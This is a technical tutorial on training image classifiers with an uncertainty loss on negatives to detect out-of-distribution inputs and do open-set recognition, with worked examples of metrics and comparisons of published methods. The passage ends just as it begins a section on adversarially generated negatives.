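# Training a classifier to be uncertain on generated negatives, for out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition

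## Unfamiliar inputs and how their detection is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing when an input to a trained machine-learning model differs in kind from its training data. An image classifier learns a fixed set of classes, but its users cannot prevent it from receiving images of other things. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the examples of a food classifier that receives selfies and a driving system that encounters an object absent from its training data. An ordinary classifier gives such inputs one of its own labels, often with high confidence.

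One remedy is to train the classifier on *negatives*, inputs that stand in for unfamiliar ones, as well as on the labelled images. A penalty called the uncertainty loss pushes the classifier to spread its probability evenly over its classes on each negative. Negatives can be real, meaning that someone collected them, or generated by a model or a sampling rule. Judging whether the training works takes care, because researchers report several measures and two papers can use the same name for different quantities.

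### Why a classifier always picks a class

Take a classifier for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. For each image the network computes ten numbers, the *logits*, one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all ten exponentials:

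pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The ten results are positive and add up to 1 whatever the image shows. If it shows a fox, all the probability still goes to the ten classes, because the network has no output for anything else. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) blamed this forced choice for a well-known problem at the time, which was that networks confidently labeled images that meant nothing to a person.

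Suppose the fox produces a logit of 5 for dog and 0 for each of the other nine classes. Since exp(5) is about 148.4 and exp(0) is 1, softmax gives dog a probability of 148.4/157.4, or 94.3%, and every other class about 0.6%. The largest probability is the classifier's *confidence*. With a lead of 2 instead of 5, the confidence would be 45%, so a moderate gap between logits becomes a large gap between probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 100 from every logit would leave the confidence at 94.3%. Some later detection scores work by including the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

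*Entropy* measures how spread out the probabilities are: H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. It is zero when one class has everything and reaches its maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30, when each class has 10%. For the fox it is 0.34. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one distribution lies from another. From the uniform distribution u, which gives each class 10%, to the classifier's output p it is

KL(u‖p) = Σ uₖ ln(uₖ/pₖ)

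and it equals zero only if the output is perfectly even. For the fox it comes to 2.26. The order matters: KL(p‖u), which is simply ln 10 − H(p), comes to 1.96. Both orders have the same minimum, but KL(u‖p) grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero, while KL(p‖u) can never exceed ln 10.

### Two tasks and their vocabulary

OOD detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the distribution of the training data. In *open-set recognition*, the system must also label inputs from known classes correctly, while rejecting all others. In practice, it computes the most likely class and a score, then returns the class if the score reaches a threshold and "unknown" otherwise.

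How much the two tasks overlap depends on how the input differs from the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples for a classifier of dogs and cats: a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, and a fox. The dog looks unlike the training photographs but still has a correct label (*covariate shift*), whereas the fox belongs to neither class (*semantic shift*). Open-set recognition concerns only the fox. OOD detection in its broad sense also covers the dog, though it is far from obvious that the dog should be rejected, since a good classifier ought to recognise it. Yang and colleagues report that most work on OOD detection targets semantic shift. For that kind of shift, the two tasks are the same problem, which is to reject the fox without losing accuracy on dogs and cats.

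Open-set recognition and OOD detection still use different benchmarks by convention. Researchers in open-set recognition usually split one dataset by class, for instance training on six of the ten handwritten digits in MNIST and treating the other four as unknown. Researchers in OOD detection treat one whole dataset as familiar and other datasets as unfamiliar. For example, they may train on CIFAR-10 and test against SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 images in both class and general appearance, so we can't tell from a good result which difference the detector picked up.

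*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) tested methods from both literatures on both kinds of benchmark and found that methods that did well on one tended to do well on the other. Ranking inputs by an ordinary classifier's confidence gave an average AUROC, a ranking measure on which guessing scores 50%, of 93.4% on six OOD datasets and 88.9% on four open-set splits. Ranking by the largest logit instead gave 94.4% and 90.3%.

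According to Yang and colleagues, open-set recognition discourages extra training data by design, because its theory is meant to guarantee a bound on risk. This would rule out negatives altogether. In practice, however, negatives have been used: van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, trace the use of real negatives back to the earliest open-set methods. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that different fields have presented training on outliers as new under different names, including "Outlier Exposure" and "background modeling".

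*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018), which also introduced the open-set curve, divides all possible classes into *known classes*, which the network must classify, and *unknown classes*, which it must reject. The unknown classes that supply negatives for training are called *known unknowns*. The rest, called *unknown unknowns*, appear only when the network is in use, and their number is unlimited.

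A fair test must therefore use unknown classes that supplied no negatives. Van den Bergh and colleagues, for example, train on four CIFAR-10 classes, draw negatives from 10 or 50 classes of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, and test on another 10 or 50. If they had tested on the classes that supplied the negatives, they would mostly have measured ordinary classification with one more category.

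### Open-space risk

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) first formally stated the open-set problem. It starts with a linear classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds with a plane. The classifier labels everything on one side of the plane as dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training set, so a raccoon that falls on that side is labeled a dog. This happens because the training data required a boundary only between dogs and the other animals in the training set.

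They call the region far from all known data *open space*. *Open-space risk* is the share of the territory labelled "dog" that lies in it:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier recognises a dog and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space, and S is a large ball containing both O and the training examples of dogs. A classifier that accepts only a tight region around its training examples has a low risk, and one that accepts half of all space has a risk close to 1. Open-set recognition means finding the f that minimises R_O(f) + λR_E(f). The weight λ controls how much the training error R_E counts, and without R_E the best f would recognise almost nothing.

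This is more a way of thinking than a quantity anyone computes for a deep network. Scheirer and colleagues themselves present the formula as one possibility among several, and *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018), a survey, concedes that the risk is hard to quantify when the unknown classes are missing from training. They also proposed a simpler number, *openness*, which depends only on class counts:

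openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + classes to recognise))

Training on six digits and testing on all ten gives an openness of 13%, while training on four classes and testing on those plus fifty others gives 63%. Openness doesn't depend on how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones, though this similarity can matter more than the number of unknown classes.

In the 2013 paper, Scheirer and colleagues make a remark that is close to the idea behind the uncertainty loss. Far from the data, they argue, there is no reason to favour any label, so by the principle of indifference all labels, known and unknown, should get equal probability. A softmax over ten known classes has no output for unknown labels, so it can only give 10% to each of the ten, and rejecting the input still requires a threshold.

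### The confidence-threshold baseline

The simplest detector needs no new training. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) take an ordinary classifier and reject any input for which its confidence falls below a threshold. They tested this on images, text and speech, and found that the confidence value alone is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar, but that ranking inputs by confidence separates unfamiliar from familiar ones fairly well. A classifier of MNIST digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but its confidence on real digits was usually higher still, so the AUROC was 90%. For a CIFAR-10 classifier shown photographs of scenes, the average confidence was 72% and the AUROC was 95%.

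The baseline did worse when the unfamiliar data was more like the training data. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newswire had an average confidence of 93% on weblog text, and the AUROC for telling the two apart was only 61%. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the KL divergence from the uniform distribution as the score, which uses all the probabilities instead of just the largest. Its results were very similar to those of plain confidence.

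Ten years later, the confidence threshold is still the standard baseline, and van den Bergh and colleagues describe it as the default for both tasks. *TriScore* (2026) introduces a more elaborate score and compares it with the threshold on four small open-set splits. The threshold's AUROC averages 83.4%, against 83.5% for the new score and 84.9% for a score based on nearest neighbours. These benchmarks are old and easy, and they are not the paper's main evidence, but the results show that a more elaborate score may add little when the classifier stays the same.

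### Scoring a detector

Raising the threshold makes the detector reject more familiar images but accept fewer unfamiliar ones, such as foxes. The ten invented results below, for the CIFAR-10 classifier, are enough to compute all the common measures.

| Image | Known class? | Label given | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ship | yes | ship | 0.99 |
| horse | yes | horse | 0.95 |
| cat | yes | dog (wrong) | 0.90 |
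| fox | no | dog | 0.85 |
| truck | yes | truck | 0.80 |
| camel | no | horse | 0.60 |
| bicycle | no | automobile | 0.45 |
| deer | yes | deer | 0.40 |
| teapot | no | frog | 0.30 |
| house number | no | ship | 0.20 |

**AUROC** is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of unknown inputs accepted as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. The table gives 25 pairs of a known and an unknown image, and the known image scores higher in 21 of them, so AUROC is 21/25, or 84%. In the other four pairs, the fox scores higher than the truck, and the fox, the camel and the bicycle each score higher than the deer. AUROC does not depend on how common unknown inputs are, so results are comparable across test sets, but it is a poor guide to how many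 alarms in daily use will be false. Some papers therefore also report the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which does depend on how common unknown inputs are.

**FPR95** is the share of unknown inputs the detector accepts when the threshold lets through 95% of the known ones. With only five known images, all five must pass, so the threshold drops to the deer's score of 0.40. The fox, the camel and the bicycle then pass too, and FPR95 is 60%, mostly because of one hard image of a deer. Hard known inputs can also raise FPR95 in real comparisons. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals* (2026), ranking by the largest logit gave the best AUROC on one test split but had an FPR95 of 90.7%, against 70.9% for the paper's own method.

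Some papers, including one of the most influential, reverse the classes when they calculate FPR95. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) train with the uncertainty loss on large sets of real negatives and count OOD inputs as the positive class. Their FPR95 is the share of *normal* inputs the detector flags when it catches 95% of the anomalies. To catch all five unknown images in the table, the threshold has to rise above the fox's 0.85, which also flags the truck and the deer. The same ten scores now give 40% instead of 60%. Hendrycks and colleagues report 34.9% for the plain confidence threshold on CIFAR-10, so about a third of ordinary CIFAR-10 images would raise a false alarm. That figure isn't comparable with an FPR95 of the usual kind. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves it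 unchanged.

None of these measures registers that the classifier called the cat a dog. The **open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve** does. For each threshold it plots the *correct classification rate*, the share of known inputs that the system both accepts and names correctly, against the share of unknown inputs it accepts:

- At a threshold of 0.90 the system accepts the ship, the horse and the cat. Two of the five known images count as correct (40%), and no unknown image gets in.
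- At 0.80 the figures are 60% and 20%.
- At 0.40 they are 80% and 60%.
- Below that, correct classification stays at 80%, the classifier's ordinary accuracy, while false acceptance climbs to 100%.

The area under this curve is the chance that a random known input is classified correctly and also ranks above a random unknown one. In the table, this holds for 16 of 25 pairs, or 64%. The AUROC is 84%, and the mislabelled cat accounts for the whole difference. Other papers report one point on the curve. *SmoothOperator* (2026) reports the correct classification rate at 5% false acceptance. The table has only five unknown images, so 5% false acceptance means accepting none of them, which gives a correct classification rate of 40%.

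Plain accuracy measures how well a network classifies but not how well it detects unfamiliar inputs, which is the reverse of AUROC. Most detection scores don't change the predicted class, so in the experiments of van den Bergh and colleagues, all but one of the scores had identical accuracy on any given network, even when they rejected different inputs.

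## The loss that asks for uncertainty, and what a classifier learns from it

For a photograph labelled "dog", an ordinary classifier trains on the cross-entropy loss, −ln p(dog), which falls to zero as dog takes all the probability. A negative has no correct label among the known classes, so it needs a different loss. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed a penalty on uneven outputs. Their classifier minimises

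E_in[−ln p(y|x)] + β · E_neg[KL(u‖p)]

The first term is the average cross-entropy over the labelled images. The second, the uncertainty loss, is the average over the negatives of the KL divergence from the uniform distribution u to the output p. The weight β sets how much the negatives count. Lee and colleagues called the whole expression the confidence loss. The uncertainty loss is 2.26 for the fox that the CIFAR-10 classifier took for a dog.

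Writing out the divergence for K classes gives

KL(u‖p) = −(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ − ln K

The first part is also a cross-entropy, the loss for an image whose label is one-tenth airplane, one-tenth automobile and so on. The second part, ln K, doesn't depend on the network, so it has no effect on training. Outlier Exposure leaves it out but otherwise uses the same loss as Lee and colleagues. Without it, the minimum penalty with ten classes is 2.30 instead of 0. Hendrycks and colleagues add that if some classes are much more common than others, the target could be the class frequencies instead of 1/K, although the uniform target worked well enough on their data.

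The two groups differ more in how they chose β. Lee and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one with the lowest detection error on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, so they tuned the loss on the kind of images they would test it on. Hendrycks and colleagues used separate validation outliers, fixing β at 0.5 for images and 1 for text, and warned that this difference meant their results were not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

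### Why this differs from maximising entropy

Researchers often describe the uncertainty loss as maximising the entropy of the output. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it this way but gives the KL loss above. Strictly, entropy corresponds to the divergence in the other order, KL(p‖u), and the two losses differ greatly in how strongly they correct a wrong output.

That force comes from the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as a logit rises. Training pushes the logit the opposite way, in proportion to the gradient. Since ln pₖ = zₖ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), the uncertainty loss in terms of the logits is

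KL(u‖p) = ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − (1/K) Σⱼ zⱼ − ln K

The derivative of the first term with respect to zₖ is the softmax probability pₖ, and the derivative of the second is −1/K. So

∂KL(u‖p)/∂zₖ = pₖ − 1/K

This has the same form as the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy, which is pₖ − 1 for the correct class and pₖ for the others. The size of the gradient is proportional to how far a class's probability is from its target.

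For entropy, the loss to minimise is −H = Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ. Raising zₖ raises pₖ at the rate pₖ(1 − pₖ) and lowers every other pⱼ at the rate pⱼpₖ. Substituting these rates and collecting terms gives

∂(−H)/∂zₖ = pₖ (ln pₖ + H)

Suppose a three-class classifier gives a negative the logits (4, 0, 0). The probabilities are 0.965, 0.018 and 0.018, and the entropy is 0.177. The uncertainty loss pushes the winning logit down with a force of 0.965 − 0.333 = 0.63. Entropy maximisation pushes it with a force of only 0.965 × (−0.036 + 0.177) = 0.14. The gap depends on how confident the mistake is:

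| Logits | Confidence | Push from the uncertainty loss | Push from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 57.6% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 78.7% | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| (4, 0, 0) | 96.5% | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| (8, 0, 0) | 99.9% | 0.67 | 0.005 |

For logits of the form (z, 0, 0), the push from entropy simplifies to p(1 − p)z, where p is the confidence. As z becomes large, 1 − p shrinks exponentially, which outweighs the growth in z. Entropy maximisation therefore pushes least on the most confident mistakes, which most need correcting. The weaker push could help if some of the negatives are mislabelled dogs, because the uncertainty loss pushes hard on those too.

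Wan and colleagues also object that the uniform target ignores a negative's resemblance to particular classes, an effect they call over-softening. In their example, a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks trains on school buses as negatives. The uniform target treats a bus as equally unlike all three classes, although it plainly resembles a truck. They instead use a flattened copy of the network's own output as the target, dividing the logits by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax. With logits (4, 0, 0) and T = 2, the target becomes (0.79, 0.11, 0.11), and the push on the winning logit drops from 0.63 with the uniform target to 0.18. Training also adjusts T to balance even targets against targets close to the current output.

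Compared with Outlier Exposure, this lowered FPR95 on near OOD inputs, which resemble the known classes, by 2.4% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on CIFAR-100. On far OOD inputs, it lowered FPR95 by 2.5% and 9.1%. The theory behind the method is less persuasive than these results. It consists of an upper bound on the gap between the average scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and an argument that uniform targets lower this bound, but lowering the bound doesn't prove that the gap itself is smaller.

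### The ideal output

Training on the labelled images moves the classifier's output towards their labels, and training on the negatives moves it towards uniform. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) derives the output that balances the two, assuming unlimited data and a network that can represent any function.

Take a single input x. Let p(x|in) be the density of familiar images at x, p(x|neg) the density of negatives there, and q the classifier's output. The expected loss at x is

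−p(x|in) Σₖ p(k|x,in) ln qₖ − β p(x|neg) Σₖ (1/K) ln qₖ

where p(k|x,in) is the probability of class k given that x is a familiar image. Both sums contain ln qₖ, so the expression is −Σₖ wₖ ln qₖ, with

wₖ = p(x|in) p(k|x,in) + β p(x|neg)/K

An expression of this kind is smallest when q is proportional to w. Dividing w by its total gives the ideal output:

qₖ = p(in|x) · p(k|x,in) + (1 − p(in|x))/K

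p(in|x) = p(x|in) / (p(x|in) + β p(x|neg))

By Bayes' rule, p(in|x) is the probability that x is a familiar image rather than a negative, if negatives are β times as common as familiar images. β is therefore the prior odds of a negative, so β = 1 means the two are equally common and β = 0.5 means there is one negative for every two familiar images. The number of negatives used in training doesn't change these odds, because the loss averages over them. Bitterwolf and colleagues, for example, use 256 negatives and 128 labelled images in each training step with β = 1.

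Suppose negatives are four times as dense as familiar images around the fox photograph. With β = 1, p(in|x) is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. It is 0.33 with β = 0.5 and 0.11 with β = 2. If an ideal ordinary classifier would give dog 95%, the confidence in dog under this loss is 27% with β = 1, 38% with β = 0.5 and 19% with β = 2.

The ideal classifier picks the same class as before. Every class gets the same extra probability, (1 − p(in|x))/K, so the order of the classes doesn't change unless p(in|x) is zero. The uncertainty loss therefore needn't reduce accuracy. In the experiments of Bitterwolf and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 classifier was 95.2% accurate without the loss and 95.1% accurate with it.

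"Familiar" here is relative to the negatives used in training, so an unknown input that resembles neither the in-distribution data nor those negatives may get any value of p(in|x). Where both densities are zero, p(in|x) is undefined, and the output depends on how the network extrapolates.

### Ambiguity and novelty

The fox's confidence of 27% comes from 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8/10. A blurred photograph of an animal that certainly belongs to the known classes, so that p(in|x) is 1, also gets a confidence of 27% if that is the probability of its most likely class. If the other nine classes are equally likely for both images, at 8.1% each, all ten probabilities match. No threshold or formula applied to the probabilities can then distinguish the unfamiliar animal from the blurred familiar one.

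Bitterwolf and colleagues give a neater example, in which a classifier predicts which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin shows a national design and the other is the same for every country. Half of the training photographs show the common side, and the best output for them is a probability of 1/K for each of the K countries. The negatives are photographs of poker chips, for which the uncertainty loss is also lowest when every country gets 1/K. The trained classifier gives the same output for the common side of a coin as for a poker chip, although people can easily tell the two apart.

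More training would not change this. Each common-side photograph is labelled with one country, and the labels are evenly spread across the countries. Averaged over these photographs, the cross-entropy gradient is pₖ − 1/K at every step, the same gradient that the uncertainty loss gives for a poker chip.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this confusion central to a wider criticism of OOD detection. It distinguishes *label uncertainty*, doubt about which known class is correct, from *OOD uncertainty*, doubt about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A detector based on confidence measures label uncertainty and uses it in place of OOD uncertainty, so it flags familiar inputs that are ambiguous and accepts unfamiliar ones that have the features of a known class. The paper's example of the second error is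 a classifier of cars and trucks that confidently labels a dog as a truck.

Li and colleagues' argument is strongest for classifiers trained only on known classes, because that training doesn't require them to learn what distinguishes a dog from a truck. Negatives supply part of the missing information, since the ideal confidence includes p(in|x). They can lower the confidence on the dog if they include dogs or something similar, but they don't raise it on an ambiguous truck. Li and colleagues conclude that Outlier Exposure also fails to remove the mismatch, and the coin example supports that conclusion for ambiguous inputs.

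How much this matters depends on what happens after a rejection. If a person looks at every rejected image, rejecting both the blurred animal and the fox makes sense, since the classifier would probably mislabel either. But a hospital that uses rejections to notice a new disease would not want poor scans of known diseases rejected too.

### Reject classes, binary detectors and energy

The uncertainty loss is one way to train on negatives. Another is to add a *reject class*, numbered K+1, and label every negative with it. A third is to train a *binary detector* to separate familiar images from negatives without distinguishing the classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived the ideal output of each method and found that the commonly used detection scores reduce to three combinations of the same two quantities, p(in|x) and m. Here m is the largest of the class probabilities p(k|x,in), which measures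 how clear the class would be if the image were familiar.

- s₁ = p(in|x)
- s₂ = p(in|x) · m
- s₃ = p(in|x) · m + (1 − p(in|x))/K

The uncertainty loss leads to s₃, the confidence worked out above. A binary detector estimates s₁ directly. A classifier with a reject class can provide either s₁ or s₂. Its ideal output is 1 − p(in|x) for the reject class and p(in|x) · p(k|x,in) for each known class k, so subtracting the reject probability from 1 gives s₁, and taking the largest known-class probability gives s₂.

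Energy-based training, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, scores an input by ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), its energy with the sign reversed. It adds a penalty to the ordinary cross-entropy loss for familiar images that score below one margin and for negatives that score above a second, lower margin. The ideal score then increases linearly with p(in|x), so it ranks inputs exactly as s₁ does.

The ideal energy-trained network also keeps the class probabilities of an ordinary classifier. It can do this because the energy score depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax ignores. Subtracting 10 from each of the fox's logits lowers the score from 5.06 to −4.94. The uncertainty loss has no direct effect on this level because its gradients, pₖ − 1/K, add up to zero over the classes.

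Some invented values for a ten-class problem show how the scores differ:

| Input | p(in\|x) | m | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear photograph of a dog | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| blurred animal from a known class | 1.0 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| fox | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| familiar image with no clue to its class | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| obvious negative | 0.0 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

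Only s₁ puts all three familiar images above both unfamiliar ones. s₂ separates the last two rows, the coin's common side and the poker chip, and s₃ doesn't. But s₂ still ranks the familiar image with no clue below the fox, so it only reduces the confusion between ambiguity and novelty. s₂ and s₃ differ by (1 − p(in|x))/K, which can't exceed 0.1 for ten classes or 0.01 for a hundred.

If the unfamiliar inputs at test time come from the same distribution as the negatives, s₁ is the best possible score. In practice they usually don't, so the estimate of p(in|x) may be badly wrong. The factor m then gives a second chance to catch an unfamiliar input.

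### How the methods compare in practice

To find out how much the choice matters, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the main methods with the same network, schedule and image augmentation, and β = 1. They used five settings. In four, the known classes were those of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the negatives came from either OpenImages, nearly nine million photographs that they shrank to 32 × 32 pixels, or 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of small web images. In the fifth, the known classes were nine groups of animals from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the negatives were the other ImageNet classes. They measured FPR95 on datasets that had supplied no negatives.

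Averaged over the five settings, FPR95 was 60.8% for a plain classifier and 19.5% for one trained with the uncertainty loss. With a reject class, it was between 19.3% and 19.6%, depending on the score. A binary detector that shared its network with a classifier gave 18.9%, and combining that detector with the classifier through s₂ gave 18.4%. The differences among these methods are tiny compared with their improvement over plain training.

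The averages conceal large differences between test sets. These are the FPR95 figures, in percent, for CIFAR-10 with OpenImages as negatives:

| Test set | Plain | Uncertainty loss (s₃) | Reject class (s₁) | Reject class (s₂) | Energy (s₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 47.9 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 10.4 |
| classrooms (LSUN) | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| uniform noise | 17.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
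| smooth noise | 65.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| faces (CelebA) | 76.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.4 | 42.3 | 56.4 | 44.6 | 54.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4 | 54.1 | 72.0 | 55.2 | 65.6 |
| **Mean** | 53.0 | 15.2 | 18.8 | 16.5 | 18.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from inputs that look nothing like CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, whose images come from the same source as CIFAR-10's and show similar things, the uncertainty loss lowers FPR95 by only six points, and the methods that use s₁ do worse than a plain classifier. This is probably because a CIFAR-100 image looks more like the familiar data than like a shrunken OpenImages photograph, so p(in|x) is high. The factor m still lowers the score of some of these images, which would explain why s₂ and s₃ do better. The energy result is harder to compare with the rest because, for that method, Bitterwolf and colleagues only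 fine-tuned a plain classifier for ten passes through the data.

Random variation between training runs explains some of the smaller gaps. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, mean FPR95 was 15.5% (standard deviation 0.3 points) with the uncertainty loss and 16.0% (standard deviation 0.6 points) for the reject class with s₂. The reject class with s₁ averaged 19.2%, a difference too large to be chance.

That order changes when CIFAR-100 is the familiar data. There, s₁ from a reject class had the lowest mean FPR95, 31.1%, against 35.0% for the uncertainty loss. Most of that advantage came from images of house numbers, of which s₁ accepted 11.6% and the uncertainty loss 47.4%. Training on negatives gave worse results on CIFAR-10 images, the near OOD test and the hardest case in this setting, where FPR95 was 80.6% for the plain classifier, 84.6% for the uncertainty loss and 93.9% for s₁.

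The weight β had little effect on CIFAR-10, where mean FPR95 for the uncertainty loss stayed between 14.3% and 16.2% as β went from 0.1 to 2. On CIFAR-100, mean FPR95 fell from 52.4% to 33.3% over the same range. The drop came from house numbers and noise, while FPR95 on CIFAR-10 images stayed between 82% and 85%. Under the ideal solution, β changes p(in|x) but not its ranking of inputs, so it wouldn't affect s₁. A larger β does make s₃ depend more on familiarity and less on how clear the class is.

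Negatives seem to help partly through the features the network learns, even when no loss trains the classifier to give even outputs on them. When a classifier trained only on labelled images shared a network with a binary detector, the classifier's confidence became better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Its mean FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 33.2% over five runs, compared with 53.0% for the plain classifier. The runs varied a lot, especially on uniform noise.

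A binary detector can also learn from unlabelled familiar images. Bitterwolf and colleagues kept the labels of only one in ten CIFAR-10 images. Outlier Exposure, which used only the labelled tenth, reached 72.5% accuracy and a mean FPR95 of 86.4%. The shared network, whose detector used all the images, reached 86.7% accuracy, and its detector had a mean FPR95 of 28.4%.

### The choice of negatives

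The results depend much more on the negatives than on the loss. Replacing OpenImages with Tiny Images lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 54.1% to 26.1% with the uncertainty loss, and from 72.0% to 24.8% with a reject class and s₁. Tiny Images has an unusual advantage because the makers of the CIFAR datasets drew their images from it. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR images, but the remaining negatives still have the same origin and processing. The creators of Tiny Images have withdrawn it because it contained offensive images, and Bitterwolf and colleagues knew of no replacement that worked as well.

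At the other extreme, the negatives are uniform noise. Then p(x|neg) is the same everywhere, so p(in|x) ranks inputs only by p(x|in), the density of familiar images. In the ideal case, a binary detector trained against noise is therefore equivalent to a generative model that estimates how probable each image is. In practice, such a detector separated CIFAR-10 perfectly from noise, but its mean AUROC on the other test sets was 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Two standard generative models reached 57% and 58%.

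Even realistic negatives fail if they carry an accidental artefact that the familiar images lack. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that resizing the negatives with a different interpolation method from the familiar images was enough to ruin training. The binary detector separated its training images perfectly, and the classifiers trained with the uncertainty loss or a reject class reached almost the lowest possible loss on the negatives. But none of them generalised to new test sets, because they had learned to recognise the resizing.

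### Whether a reject class overfits

Lee and colleagues had tested a reject class five years earlier and came to a much less favourable conclusion. They compared it with the uncertainty loss using SVHN house numbers as the only negatives. The text of their appendix names SVHN as the familiar data, but the results match those of their CIFAR-10 classifier. When 95% of familiar images passed, the two methods caught the following shares of unfamiliar ones:

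| Test set | Reject class | Uncertainty loss |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (used as negatives) | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| TinyImageNet objects | 0.0% | 9.9% |
| LSUN scenes | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Lee and colleagues concluded that modelling the unfamiliar data explicitly overfits to the negatives. The reject class clearly overfitted here, but the uncertainty loss did little better. Its AUROC on the three new test sets was between 14% and 35%, so it usually ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than the familiar ones. A plain classifier, trained without negatives, caught 13.6% of the TinyImageNet images and 14.0% of the LSUN scenes, more than either method. Both methods had learned to recognise house numbers, though this affected the uncertainty loss less.

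The comparison also scored the two methods differently. Lee and colleagues scored the network with the reject class by s₁, which depends entirely on how well the detector generalises from its negatives. They scored the other classifier by its confidence, which corresponds to s₃ and also depends on how clear the class is. They did not try s₂, the largest probability among the known classes, on the network with the reject class.

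Bitterwolf and colleagues later trained on SVHN negatives as well and tested more of the combinations. These are the mean AUROC figures on test sets other than SVHN:

| Method and score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty loss, s₃ | 88.4% | 78.9% |
| Reject class, s₁ | 83.6% | 66.6% |
| Reject class, s₂ | 89.6% | 77.4% |
| Shared binary detector, s₁ | 58.5% | 55.6% |

The reject class again did worse than the uncertainty loss when scored by s₁, but switching to s₂ closed or nearly closed the gap with no change to the training. The failure was also much milder than in 2017. On CIFAR-10, the reject class scored by s₁ even had a lower FPR95 than the uncertainty loss, 54.3% against 63.7%. One difference is that Lee and colleagues used an older type of network with about 80% accuracy, while the later one reached about 95%. The overfitting they saw is real, but it comes mostly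 from relying on s₁ with narrow negatives, which a reject class doesn't require.

Hendrycks and colleagues also report that classifiers with a reject option were less competitive than ordinary ones, even with Outlier Exposure's large and varied negatives. Bitterwolf and colleagues got closely matched results, which suggest that this is not a general rule. They recommend either a reject class or a shared binary detector, with s₂ as the score, as the safest choice when it isn't known what the unfamiliar inputs will be. Another argument for a reject class concerns inputs far from all the training data.

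The uncertainty loss is easier to add to an existing classifier than a reject class, because it doesn't change the output layer. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for classifying plant diseases, fine-tunes its existing five-class network for Outlier Exposure. For the reject class, it starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, on the grounds that a new class would disrupt the features the classifier had already learned.

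## Generating negatives with an adversarial network

Lee and colleagues doubted that real negatives could be enough, because the space of unfamiliar images is too large to sample and developers rarely know in advance which ones users will send. They therefore trained a second network to generate negatives near the edge of the familiar data, expecting that a classifier taught to be uncertain there would also be uncertain about everything farther out. The method did well in their tests but much worse in most later ones, and its loss function partly explains why.

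### Why negatives near the edge

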